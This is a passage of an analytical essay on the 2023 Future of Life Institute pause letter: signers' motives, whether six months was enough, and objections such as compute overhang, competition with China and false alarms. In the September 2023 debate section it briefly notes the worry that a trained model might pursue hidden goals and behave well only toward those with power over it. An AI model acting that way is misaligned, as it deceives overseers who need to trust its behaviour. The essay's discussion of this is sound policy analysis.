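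The safety researchers who signed all believed that AI development was moving too fast and wanted to get somebody's attention. Some wanted to reach the companies. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Nearly all hoped to improve the public's understanding of AI. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy with the public attention and the proposed regulations even if the moratorium failed.

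Struckman and Kupiec appear to say that a large majority of interviewees did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter, though their sentence could also mean only that those who did were not a large majority. The rest of the paper supports the first reading. A few interviewees shared the letter's concern with existential risk, while many were "far more preoccupied" with present problems such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. Most of them brought up jobs. Vardi said that society had to deal with "the clear and present danger" and declined to say whether doomsday was coming.

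The study is useful, but its evidence is weak. It was coursework without peer review, and the authors admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and at least 30% of the emails seem to have gone to people chosen for their MIT connection. Most of the dated interviews and replies are from 20 April to 8 May. A month had already passed without a pause, so it was easy for people to say they had never expected one. But the interviewees all read and approved how the paper presents them, so the individual quotations are probably fair.

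We can also learn very little about alignment researchers from this sample. Struckman and Kupiec approached early signers of every kind, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives. They thank 27 people by name, but not Bengio, Russell, Tallinn, Soares, Leahy or Krakovna. Steve Petersen, a philosopher who studies value alignment and superintelligence, is one of the few people they thank whose research is close to the field.

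James Koppel, a software researcher, was the interviewee most worried about existential risk and the firmest about stopping. He did not think systems more powerful than GPT-4 were safe to develop at all, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Yet he described the letter mainly as a way of reaching people, and said he would do a lot to convince one person to take AI risks more seriously. His case may not be typical, but it shows that someone could strongly want the pause and still sign mainly for the publicity.

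### What can be traced to the letter

Press attention is the letter's easiest effect to trace, because the reporters were writing about the letter itself. Within days, Stein-Perlman listed coverage by the New York Times, the BBC, the Washington Post, CNN and several other large outlets, and Tallinn was getting many calls from journalists every day.

Effects beyond press coverage are harder to credit to FLI, because the letter came out two weeks after GPT-4 and a few months after ChatGPT. Russell said in his podcast interview that the world was paying attention to AI "in a way that it never has before". He attributed this to large language models, which hundreds of millions of people had tried. Chace similarly thought the growing debate showed that OpenAI's strategy was working, since Altman had long argued that releasing models to the public would start such a debate.

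Tegmark gave the letter more credit. He told Albergotti that Senate hearings had followed, that politicians suddenly felt comfortable asking questions, and that people far outside AI had begun to weigh in. He said opinion polls had changed too, and cited a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. But he gave no figure from before the letter, so the poll doesn't show a change. Chace's write-up mentions anecdotal evidence that lay people support a pause once they think seriously about the risks. If so, a poll taken before the letter might have found much of the same support.

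Russell was more careful about causes. He said that China had announced strict rules after the letter, including a requirement that AI systems output true information, which language models cannot guarantee, but that he did not know whether the letter had prompted them. Chace gives an obvious alternative explanation, which is that the Chinese Communist Party does not welcome consumer products that could dilute its control.

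Russell told TIME that expressions of concern by leading scientists, including the letter, had helped to make governments receptive. He was in a good position to notice, having testified on 25 July at a Senate hearing on AI regulation about his work on keeping control of systems more powerful than humans (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). But senators had good reason to invite him with or without the letter, since he had more than 40 years of experience in AI and had written one of its best-known textbooks.

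When FLI published its superintelligence statement in 2025, The Decoder wrote that the pause letter had made headlines and sparked debate but had "no impact on the pace of the industry". Tegmark had called the letter a success in 2023 because it had brought the dangers of AI into the mainstream. That is a reasonable claim by the standard he says he set himself.

The best later evidence for his view is an open letter from staff at the AI laboratories. AInauten's *Experts are warning*, a brief news summary, reports that 1,367 researchers and engineers signed it, mainly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter appears to be "Pacing the Frontier". Russell used it to argue that catastrophic risk from AI is no longer a fringe concern. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had been conspicuously missing from the early signers in March 2023. The pause letter may have started that change, but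 the laboratory heads' own May 2023 warning about extinction and three years of much more capable models would also have pushed their staff that way.

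## The objection that six months was too short

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both thought the pause letter asked for too little, but they disagreed about whether that was a reason not to sign it.

### Two colleagues at MIRI

In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium would be "better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought six months was too short. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long, even if "safe" meant only that it did not kill everyone. On that estimate, six months is less than 2% of the time needed. He also expected the first serious failure to kill the people who might have learned from it. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs.

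Soares's reasons are less well documented. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Soares saw the letter as a step in the right direction, but Soares does not seem to have explained himself further at the time. He also signed FLI's 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Soares would have written that text differently but signed it to avoid "the narcissism of small differences".

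He is very unlikely to have signed in 2023 because he thought six months was enough. In December 2020 he had written that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", which MIRI quoted in a later strategy update. According to that update (MIRI, 2024), he and Yudkowsky both believed humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought people should work on enhancing human intelligence instead, which would take far longer than any pause FLI had in mind.

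Though Yudkowsky did not present it as a formal argument, his refusal to sign depends on three claims: that alignment will take much longer than six months, that signing the letter endorses its remedy, and that endorsing too weak a remedy misleads the public. Soares evidently accepted the first claim but signed, so he must have doubted at least one of the others.

Someone can think alignment needs more than six months without sharing MIRI's pessimism. A much more hopeful post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence called the period after GPT-4 a "golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models powerful enough to be worth experimenting on. Its writer expected a lot of progress in five years, ten times the length of the pause. But FLI wanted laboratories to agree on safety protocols and governments to start on regulation, and had not promised to solve alignment in six months.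 Yudkowsky's estimate shows that six months would not make superhuman AI safe, but not that six months would be useless.

The claim that signing the letter means endorsing its remedy is more doubtful. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* still planned to sign FLI's letter and said he would also sign a better one if it came along. He thought it was fine to sign an inexact letter to build momentum and "common knowledge of what people think".

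Ben Pace gave the best argument on the other side, in the discussion that Stein-Perlman started. If the companies paused, wrote some protocols and declared them adequate, a signer might object that no adequate protocols existed. He would then have to explain why he had signed a letter saying that experts could write them in six months, and people might reasonably stop trusting what he said in public.

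A signer can protect himself by stating his reservations, as Soares did, but they spread less widely than his name. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten simply listed Soares among the signers of a call for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky had the unusual advantage of a national audience in TIME, where he could welcome the letter and explain its shortcomings in the same article. A researcher without that platform who declined for the same reason would have looked like someone who didn't care or who opposed any slowdown.

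### Would a small request mislead people?

Yudkowsky's friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause human extinction, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build it. He thought this was the sanest reaction he had heard in 20 years. He wrote that people who reacted that way deserved to hear how bad things were, and "not be told that a six-month moratorium is going to fix it". He also thought he needed to be blunt because policymakers would never agree to something as drastic as an indefinite worldwide halt unless they understood that their own children's lives depended on it.

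One LessWrong commenter went further. He thought that people who knew about the danger had deliberately avoided explaining it to the public, that this had deceived the world even if nobody had exactly lied, and that FLI had worded its letter to continue the deception.

This is too harsh on FLI, which never said that six months would fix the problem and asked in the letter whether we should risk losing control of our civilization. Still, readers may infer the size of a problem from the size of the proposed remedy. The writer at Planned Obsolescence was unsure whether steps "in the right direction, but not sufficient" help people understand a problem or mislead them about what it would take to solve it. Another commenter on LessWrong was fairly sure that this request would fail and that he and others would have to make a similar one later with a better policy, which would make them look bad.

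Later events fit that second fear better than Yudkowsky's. In 2025 Mowshowitz complained that people had for years used the pause letter "as a club" against anyone who warned about future AI, by claiming that the person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now. The people he describes remembered the letter as an extreme demand and had not concluded from it that a short break would make AI safe. Mowshowitz was describing his own experience of public arguments, and a survey might have found more false reassurance than he noticed. But if he is right, Yudkowsky's preferred demand would have been even easier to use against people who warned about AI.

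### What "at least" adds

FLI asked for a pause of "at least 6 months", so Pace's original objection did not apply. The reader who corrected him added that anyone who doubted that adequate protocols existed could read the letter as supporting an indefinite pause. After sleeping on it, Pace confirmed that he was not signing, but by then his reasons concerned the role of government, not the length of the pause.

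The wording "at least 6 months" is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who hadn't misread it. He quoted it in his opening sentence and wrote "this 6-month moratorium" in the next. "At least" sets a minimum, so a laboratory that stopped for six months and resumed the following day would have fully complied with the letter's call for a pause. A signer who wanted a longer halt could have pointed to the letter's more general statement that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident about its effects, but a company eager to resume could have said that it was confident.

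People summarising the letter also tended to omit the words "at least", and the Future of Life Institute was among the first to do so. In its FAQ of 31 March, it described its request as a pause "for 6 months", and in its newsletter of the same date it asked laboratories to "temporarily pause". Two years later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* said the letter had called for a specific policy "on a clear time frame". If even sympathetic organisations remembered a fixed term, most of the public probably did too.

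FLI also reassured people who worried about China that other countries could not catch up in six months. That reassurance works only if the pause ends after about six months, so FLI could not consistently offer an open-ended halt to people who thought six months was too short.

### A short pause as a precedent

Mowshowitz answered Yudkowsky without relying on the phrase "at least". In his 2023 roundup, he granted that the pause would achieve very little directly. Laboratories could have put the idle computing power into GPT-4, then trained its successor six months later with better techniques. He thought the pause mattered almost entirely for its "symbolic value" and the groundwork it would lay.

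He thought the biggest obstacle to coordination is often that nobody believes the others will coordinate. By his count, at most four organisations could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. If they all stopped once, each would have some reason to trust the others next time. They could then use the pause to agree on safety protocols, which could serve as a basis for regulation.

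Mowshowitz compared this with the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. OpenAI released a more capable version than the one the centre had tested, and added plug-ins less than two weeks later, so the tests could not have offered much protection. He still valued them as practice for tests that would matter.

I think this is a good argument for pausing but a weaker one for signing, because a request that every laboratory ignores sets a less useful precedent than an actual pause, and Mowshowitz did not expect laboratories to stop. Even a successful pause might have set a poor precedent. The writer at Planned Obsolescence worried that if laboratories went straight back to building powerful models after six months, people would conclude that the pause had been "performative or meaningless".

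Mowshowitz's later account weakens the case further. In 2025 he disclosed that he had declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, and said he had been wrong even to be happy that it existed. His reasons for the change of mind were how opponents had used the letter and his belief that it had weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months later. He did not say that six months was the wrong length or that practice at coordinating was worthless.

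By 2024 MIRI was asking for something much closer to Yudkowsky's demand than to FLI's. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) describes a new strategy of seeking government agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. Soares, who had backed a modest first step in 2023, was by then MIRI's president, and the organisation sought this longer halt without waiting for the first step to succeed.

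"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter written by laboratory employees in July 2026, asked for the groundwork without the pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz called this one of the letter's key moves, because people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow anything down. FLI's letter had asked for both, so anyone who wanted laboratories to learn to coordinate also had to endorse stopping in March 2023 for a set period.

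### Why six months?

Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and suspected that people wanted time to get papers ready for AI conferences. Mowshowitz, who quoted Aaronson's questions in the roundup, found this far too cynical. He answered that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything, that nobody would agree to six years, and that "you have to pick some period".

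This is an honest answer, but it addresses what companies might accept rather than how long the work would take. FLI's answers have the same gap. Its remark about foreign competitors explains why the pause should not be much longer than six months, and it admitted that the governance work would take longer, so six months was not an estimate of the time needed. Jaan Tallinn said that people inside FLI debated six months against an indefinite pause, which also makes the number sound like a tactical choice. Astral Codex Ten reported that many people had mocked the letter, saying nobody had an argument for a six-month delay. They had a point, although a number chosen because people might agree to it isn't necessarily a bad one.

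According to Mowshowitz, Robin Hanson pointed out that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". If the danger comes from models whose behaviour nobody can predict, waiting until a particular date does not remove it.

Hanson opposed the pause, but Yudkowsky would have agreed with him that six months was too short to make AI safe. Their agreement is awkward for FLI, because it means that a six-month pause needs some other justification. That could be buying time to write protocols or setting a precedent.

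### The missing condition for resuming

Aaronson asked what would show that it was safe to resume training larger models, "or at least that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of scaling". Without an answer, he thought, the precautionary principle (holding back from something potentially harmful until there is good evidence that it is safe) might justify pausing forever.

A usable condition would have had to settle at least four things:

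- what evaluators should measure, such as whether a model has dangerous abilities or whether it reliably does what its developers intend
- what result would count as good enough
- who would run the tests and who would decide
- whether the pause would continue or lapse if no laboratory met the standard

FLI partly answered the question of who by calling for independent outside experts to audit the protocols. Otherwise, it gave only the general standard that AI systems should be safe beyond a reasonable doubt and that people should be confident their effects will be good. According to a summary in the comments on the Planned Obsolescence post, Matthew Barnett objected at the time that the moratorium had no clear rule for ending it and no detailed plan for what should follow.

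Laboratories could use the computation threshold that FLI suggested in its FAQ to decide which training runs to stop, but not when to resume them, because the amount of computation a run uses does not change as researchers learn more about safety.

Mowshowitz worried that FLI's standard was close to a ban in practice, because hardly any technology with wide effects on society could meet a requirement that its makers be confident beforehand that its effects would be good. He thought anyone who wanted a ban should say so openly, as Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky objected that the pause would end far too soon, while Mowshowitz feared that the standard might never let it end, and the letter contained a sentence to support each of them.

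His own condition was narrower. He would resume when there was "acceptably little" existential risk, which he would judge by many robust checks that models were nowhere near the dangerous thresholds, without demanding a mathematical proof. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that evaluators could already test what a model was capable of, as the Alignment Research Center had, but could not yet test whether it was aligned. A workable condition in 2023 would therefore probably have had to depend on showing that the next model was too weak to be catastrophic. That gets harder to show as models improve, and eventually evaluators would need an alignment test too.

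The Planned Obsolescence writer preferred pauses with no fixed length. Outside auditors would check each new generation of models for dangerous abilities, developers would make the next models only slightly bigger, and then everyone would stop and test again. The most important pause would come when the next model might be able to replace humans entirely, and it would last as long as alignment researchers needed. This plan requires someone to recognise the crucial model before training it, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could. He thought a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

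FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement set no fixed period. It called for a prohibition to remain until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The ban would therefore continue by default, but the statement does not specify how broad the consensus must be, how to measure it, or what evidence the scientists should require.

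The stated conditions drew a new objection from Dean Ball, a critic of the statement. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he would have kept quiet if FLI had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Ball objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research could continue in practice under that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that FLI included the conditions to win over people like Ball.

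## The objection that a training pause would backfire

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that six months would make anyone safe. Other critics thought a pause could do harm even if every laboratory obeyed it. They feared that researchers would turn to better training methods, that OpenAI would lose its lead to less careful rivals, that unused computing power would allow a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed, and that people would ignore the next warning.

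### Better methods in place of bigger models

Steven Byrnes declined to sign because he expected a pause to shift laboratories' effort toward research into new methods. He agreed with the signers that very dangerous AI was coming and that the world was not ready for it. He wanted it to arrive later because he thought preparations were making slow but steady progress. But he believed that research into new methods was the main path to such AI in 2023, and that training ever-larger models would become the main path only later. If laboratories were barred from larger runs, he expected them to "figure out how to get more capabilities" from the computing power they were still allowed. If this substitution argument is right, the pause would speed up the work that worried him most.

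Byrnes made the argument in a comment under LessWrong's copy of the letter, and he reused much of the wording a month later in an FAQ, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023). In the FAQ, he wrote that a pause on unprecedentedly large training runs was probably good if "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world, will be a large language model. He thought a pause was probably counterproductive if it will be something very different, which is what he expects. He estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good graphics chip. With better algorithms, then, a dangerous system might need no more computing power than GPT-4, and possibly much less, so a limit set at GPT-4's level would not cover it.

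Byrnes saw some benefits in the letter, such as practice for later and less investment in AI, but he did not think they outweighed substitution. He instead wanted researchers to stop publishing ideas that bring transformative AI closer, and their managers to stop rewarding them for it. He pointed to SpaceX as a company that publishes far less than AI companies do. He admitted that publishing less would not delay transformative AI by much.

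In a later exchange about the FAQ, someone who appears to be Byrnes himself listed reasons a pause might slow down or speed up research into methods. Research might slow down because AI coding assistants would be worse, because companies would have less profit to reinvest, or because the value of some methods becomes clear only in training runs at least as large as GPT-4's. It might speed up because giant runs would no longer distract people from it, and because more companies could afford to reach the frontier once it stopped moving and would then compete on methods alone. The writer thought, without great confidence, that a pause would lead to more research overall. The other person in the exchange guessed that laboratories were already working so hard on methods that a pause would add little.

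### How much faster research would have to go

A short calculation shows how strong the substitution would need to be. "Effective compute" is the number of operations used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets out of each operation. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, or about 3.9-fold (the square root of 15) over half a year.

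During a six-month pause, training compute stays fixed and only efficiency grows. At its previous rate of 3 times a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.7. To fully make up for the lost growth in compute, it would have to grow by a factor of 15 a year, doubling about every three months instead of every seven and a half.

Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate was higher, with efficiency growing about sixfold a year. The table repeats the calculation with that figure and the same growth in training compute.

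| | Efficiency grows 3 times a year | Efficiency grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute over six months without a pause | 3.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Growth over six months with a pause | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Yearly efficiency growth that would cancel the pause | 15 times | 30 times |
| Delay, if the old growth rates then resume | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |

On the newer estimate, a six-month pause would still delay progress, though by less than three months, which is shorter than FLI would have wanted. Efficiency growth would have to rise from sixfold to thirtyfold a year to cancel that delay, and moving some engineers from large runs to research on methods would be very unlikely to raise it that much.

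Byrnes has a good answer to this. Effective compute measures progress with roughly the kind of model that companies already build, but he is worried about a different kind. One new idea could matter more to him than any gain in the efficiency of training language models, and the calculation can't account for that.

His prediction that people short of computing power would use it more efficiently looks good in hindsight. The Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American limits on chip exports, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Going by its published figures, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and the model outscored the original GPT-4 on standard tests. A cap fixed at GPT-4's training compute would therefore have stopped holding models to GPT-4's abilities within two years. The export limits may not have caused the efficiency gain,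 though, because companies with plenty of chips were becoming more efficient too.

His other premise, that language models will not become transformative, is still in dispute. In June 2026 he added a note to the FAQ saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess engines, which keep improving without ever coming close to taking over the world. He now says that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter. This is harder to refute than the claim that they will plateau, because progress on the things they are good at is not evidence against it. Anyone who expects language models to become dangerous has much less reason to fear substitution.

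### Spending OpenAI's lead

Another commenter on LessWrong was content for OpenAI to stay ahead. They argued that a company with a clear lead can slow down for safety without being overtaken, and that its rivals have less reason to rush if they don't expect to catch it. A pause would "burn six months of that lead" and might leave several companies about level. The commenter also trusted OpenAI more than Meta, Baidu or the Chinese government, because it at least acknowledged existential risk and had a safety plan.

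The evidence for the lead was reasonable but not conclusive. Google's chatbot Bard, released in the same month as GPT-4, seemed worse than GPT-3.5. The commenter also noted that more than half of the GPT-3 paper's 30 authors were still at OpenAI nearly three years later, while all but one of the researchers who wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind these models, had left Google. Someone else replied that Google had described at least two internal models better than the one behind Bard, so Bard's weakness did not mean that Google's research was behind.

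Matthew Barnett, an Epoch researcher whose critique circulated widely that week, made a similar argument. He thought one leading developer was safer than several at about the same level, and that shrinking OpenAI's lead would increase its incentive to cut corners. He added that better methods keep making powerful models cheaper to train, so if the largest companies were kept from training bigger models, more companies could catch up and competition would increase.

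The letter's supporters replied that the laboratories were supposed to spend the pause writing safety protocols together. The first commenter answered that FLI had not said what share of their staff the laboratories should commit, so DeepMind could assign a couple of teams to the protocols and keep the rest working towards GPT-4's level, which the letter allowed. The criticism is fair, because the limit restricted the leading laboratory immediately but did not affect the others until they caught up.

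Zvi Mowshowitz gave the most useful reply, in his roundup on thezvi. He was not sure OpenAI led where it mattered, since its lead in consumer products might not extend to research. He also doubted that a six-month pause would meaningfully reduce any lead: "If it would cut into it, the lead wasn't worth much." More importantly, he pointed out that a lead helps only if the leader will later give some of it up, at the right time and reasonably often, so people who wanted to protect OpenAI's lead were relying on OpenAI to do that.

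OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted about a year, with no pause in place. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. One participant in the 2023 discussion had not counted Anthropic as part of the race, believing that it was committed to not pushing the state of the art.

OpenAI was ahead in March 2023, as the critics said, and six months would have been a large part of its lead. But OpenAI later lost that lead anyway, without having used it to pause on its own, so giving up six months of it for a joint pause would have been a smaller loss than the critics thought.

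### Competition with China

Some critics expected China to carry on if American companies stopped. One commenter from Germany thought China and Russia saw reaching human-level AI first as crucial to world dominance, and that their current leaders would not slow down for ethical reasons or under pressure. Others asked how anyone could enforce a pause on companies working secretly for a government, or get the US Congress to legislate against a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

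Supporters did not accept that China would race ahead. In the discussion Stein-Perlman started, a commenter called JWS argued that if China wanted this to be its century, a misaligned AI would be a sure way to lose it. Greg Colbourn noted that the letter addressed "all" laboratories and "governments" in the plural, and hoped that its best-known signatories were contacting Chinese laboratories and the United Nations. A LessWrong commenter said China also had reason to want a delay, because its censors would need time to work out how to control chatbots.

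People also disagreed about how far China lagged in language models. One commenter thought it was well behind, while another was impressed by the large training runs of a group at Tsinghua University. Both could be right, since a country can have excellent researchers and still lack the chips for the largest runs.

The gap later proved small for some important advances. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. By 2025 FLI could not safely have repeated its assurance that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

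DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence that China would have overtaken the United States during a pause, because DeepSeek was using an approach that OpenAI had just shown to work. If the leader stops, followers can still catch up, but to get ahead they must find the next advance themselves. That takes longer, and the argument from China holds only if they would do it before the pause ended.

The argument also applies much more strongly to a pause by Americans alone than to the joint pause FLI requested. But FLI had not explained how to get China to join, so a critic could reasonably have expected an attempt at a joint pause to end with only Americans pausing.

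### Compute overhang

Barnett's main objection was that AI would advance too abruptly once a pause ended. During a ban on large runs, chips keep improving, companies keep buying them, and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban is lifted, companies can immediately train much larger models than anyone has trained before. The unused capacity that builds up during the ban is called a compute overhang, or hardware overhang, and it replaces several small steps in AI progress with a large one. Barnett thought AI would go best if it improved in small steps, because people could then test their safety ideas on each slightly stronger model.

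He expected a longer ban to be worse. People would see the overhang growing, fear the jump and extend the ban, which would make the overhang grow further. Then something like a world war might make a government lift the ban overnight. He thought progress was gradual in 2023 mainly because no company could suddenly make its training runs a million times larger, and that a long ban might remove that limit.

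The table assumed that training compute starts growing again from where it stopped. If companies instead kept installing chips throughout the pause and used them all on a catch-up run, their training compute would immediately grow by a factor of the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Combined with the 1.7 times gain from efficiency, this would bring effective compute to 3.9 times, the same as without a pause. With the December 2025 estimate, it would go from 2.4 to 5.5 times, again matching the figure without a pause. The only remaining delay would be the time it takes to complete the run.

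Catch-up makes substitution matter much more. Without it, efficiency had to grow 15-fold a year to cancel the pause, but with a full catch-up, any growth above the usual threefold a year leaves the laboratories further ahead than if they had never stopped. If the pause raised efficiency growth only to fourfold a year, effective compute after the catch-up run would be about 4.5 times its starting level instead of 3.9. Byrnes's and Barnett's arguments are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

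A 2.2-fold jump is still modest. Mowshowitz thought overhang was a real concern for long pauses but not worth worrying about for a six-month one, and the arithmetic supports him. GPT-4 was a bigger step, about eightfold by FLI's estimate, with no pause before it. A two-year pause would allow a 25-fold jump. Barnett's factor of a million would take more than eight and a half years at this rate.

Lifting the ban gradually would help, but less than it might seem. Barnett believed that progress would still be more abrupt afterwards than without a moratorium, though he said that showing this would probably require a mathematical model. The simple model used here partly supports him. For training compute to rejoin its old trend six months after the pause, it would have to grow by a factor of 5 in those six months, compared with the usual 2.2. A regulator could prevent this by permanently holding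 companies to the old rate of growth, but the letter did not spell out permanent limits.

### The debate of September 2023

In September 2023, as the six months ran out, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. Everyone involved thought that AI was dangerous, and many had signed FLI's letter, but nobody defended a simple six-month pause.

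Most people thought a six-month pause would be useless because the companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big run. They also thought it might do harm, by letting unused capacity build up (an "overhang") and causing companies to lose their leads. The first objection weakens the second, because if no company was going to start a larger run in those six months, a pause would not have built up much unused capacity or reduced OpenAI's lead by much.

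Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the most discussed case against pausing. She argued that alignment researchers learn by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She described the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as an earlier "pause", when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced theories she considered mostly useless or misleading.

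Her version of the overhang argument relied on the strong assumption that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in ability. If models improve gradually, people can use a well-tested model to help align the next one. She noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years, so a ten-year pause that let chip development continue would make AI systems at least 16 times faster. Better chips would also improve existing models by letting them try many answers and check their own work.

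Over six months, though, her figure implies an improvement of only about 15%. Most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute must therefore come from spending more money. The size of the overhang after a short pause depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips during it. They probably would, since they could use the chips to run GPT-4 for paying customers.

Belrose also expected governments to implement a pause badly. Some countries would stay out and try to get ahead, and the least careful researchers would go to work for laboratories there, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad. Legal ones would look for loopholes, such as building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. This is the substitution Byrnes described, but made by companies to get round a rule. She feared that the powers governments would need to enforce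 a worldwide pause could lead to permanent global tyranny.

David Manheim, another participant, complained that Belrose was attacking a straw man. He did not want an immediate temporary pause either, because nobody could monitor or enforce one, and he thought that if one company or country stopped alone, the least responsible would gain an advantage. He wanted a stopgap while governments set up international regulation, and said nobody was proposing to stop for a while and then remove every limit. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that regulation would follow, and asked whether a pause without it would leave the world worse off than no pause.

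Her question is fair, but it raises a bigger problem for Manheim's plan than for the letter. A stopgap that dragged on for years while governments negotiated could leave a very large overhang, while a six-month pause that led to nothing would have left a fairly small one.

Gerald Monroe thought the spread of nuclear weapons showed that countries would not give up something so powerful. Manheim answered that arms treaties had limited that spread, and that bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning had worked. He later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had claimed.

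Barnett, known as one of the letter's main critics, focused on pauses that never end. He noted that scientists had lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but a 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests had turned into a treaty, and he was unsure whether bans on editing inherited human genes would ever be lifted. He argued that an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse and release a huge overhang or need ever harsher enforcement. He was "quite uncertain" about a brief pause.

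The deepest disagreement was about alignment. Belrose took GPT-4's good behaviour as a sign that alignment was going well. She argued that developers have a great advantage over parents and animal trainers because they can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network. Byrnes and others replied that training a model to behave well might produce one that pursues different goals and behaves well only towards people who have power over it. On that view, good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. People who expected alignment to be fairly easy opposed a pause, and most pessimists would change their minds about a particular system if shown that it was safe.

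Neither side settled whether an imperfect pause is better than none. *We're not ready*, a post on pausing and responsible scaling, tentatively supported one in some cases. Its writer was hopeful about a ban that began with weak enforcement and did nothing to slow progress in chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. The writer had "very low confidence" in this view, which depends on the signal leading to better enforcement before the overhang grew too large.

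### Would a false alarm weaken the next one?

Several people preferred to save a pause for later because researchers learn more from stronger models. Six months just before dangerous AI would therefore be worth more than six months in 2023. If a careful country were two years ahead of its rivals at that point, it could spend nearly all of that time on safety and still finish first. The difficulty is recognising when to pause. Barnett had argued in March that it would be obvious when AI was getting dangerous, but Mowshowitz didn't think anyone would know when the last safe step had come.

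Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection is also about timing. According to thezvi, he thought calling for a pause in March 2023 was crying wolf and would interfere with future alarms, and that six months would achieve nothing. His argument about future alarms holds only if the next models turn out harmless, the public remembers that safety researchers wanted to stop them, and people trust those researchers less as a result.

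The call for a pause could backfire in two ways. If companies paused and found nothing frightening, people might come to see an AI pause as an "overreaction to a big nothing", a phrase from the later exchange about Byrnes's FAQ. Someone who was apparently Byrnes thought it was stupid to blame people for preparations that had been sensible at the time, but said that politicians do get blamed for overpreparing. If companies refused to pause, a LessWrong commenter feared, everyone would learn that they could ignore "those silly AI safety people" and nothing bad would happen.

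The other person in that exchange suggested that the organisers state in advance what the pause was for and what would count as success, such as substantial new alignment research, so that an uneventful six months would not look like a mistake. FLI had partly done this by asking for safety protocols, but readers were likely to remember its more alarming questions better.

Mowshowitz rejected the objection because he thought coordination had to begin early: "When it isn't too early, it is already too late." One of the letter's defenders in the September debate also argued that FLI called for a pause because companies were racing to run giant experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because it was alarmed by a particular model. That reason would hold even if the next experiment proved harmless. This is a good reading of the letter, though the public was unlikely to make the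 distinction.

The models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, so Aschenbrenner's first premise held, but the public did not stop listening. FLI's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence collected more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. FLI's own polling, quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, found 64% agreement with the ban and 5% support for the status quo. The first alarm didn't make a second one impossible, but these numbers don't rule out that it did some damage, because FLI had an interest in the result and AI had become far more prominent since 2023.

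Mowshowitz's complaint that people used the pause letter to attack anyone who warned about AI is the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's argument. It suggests that the letter hurt those who gave warnings because they had to keep answering for it, but they could still get people to listen.

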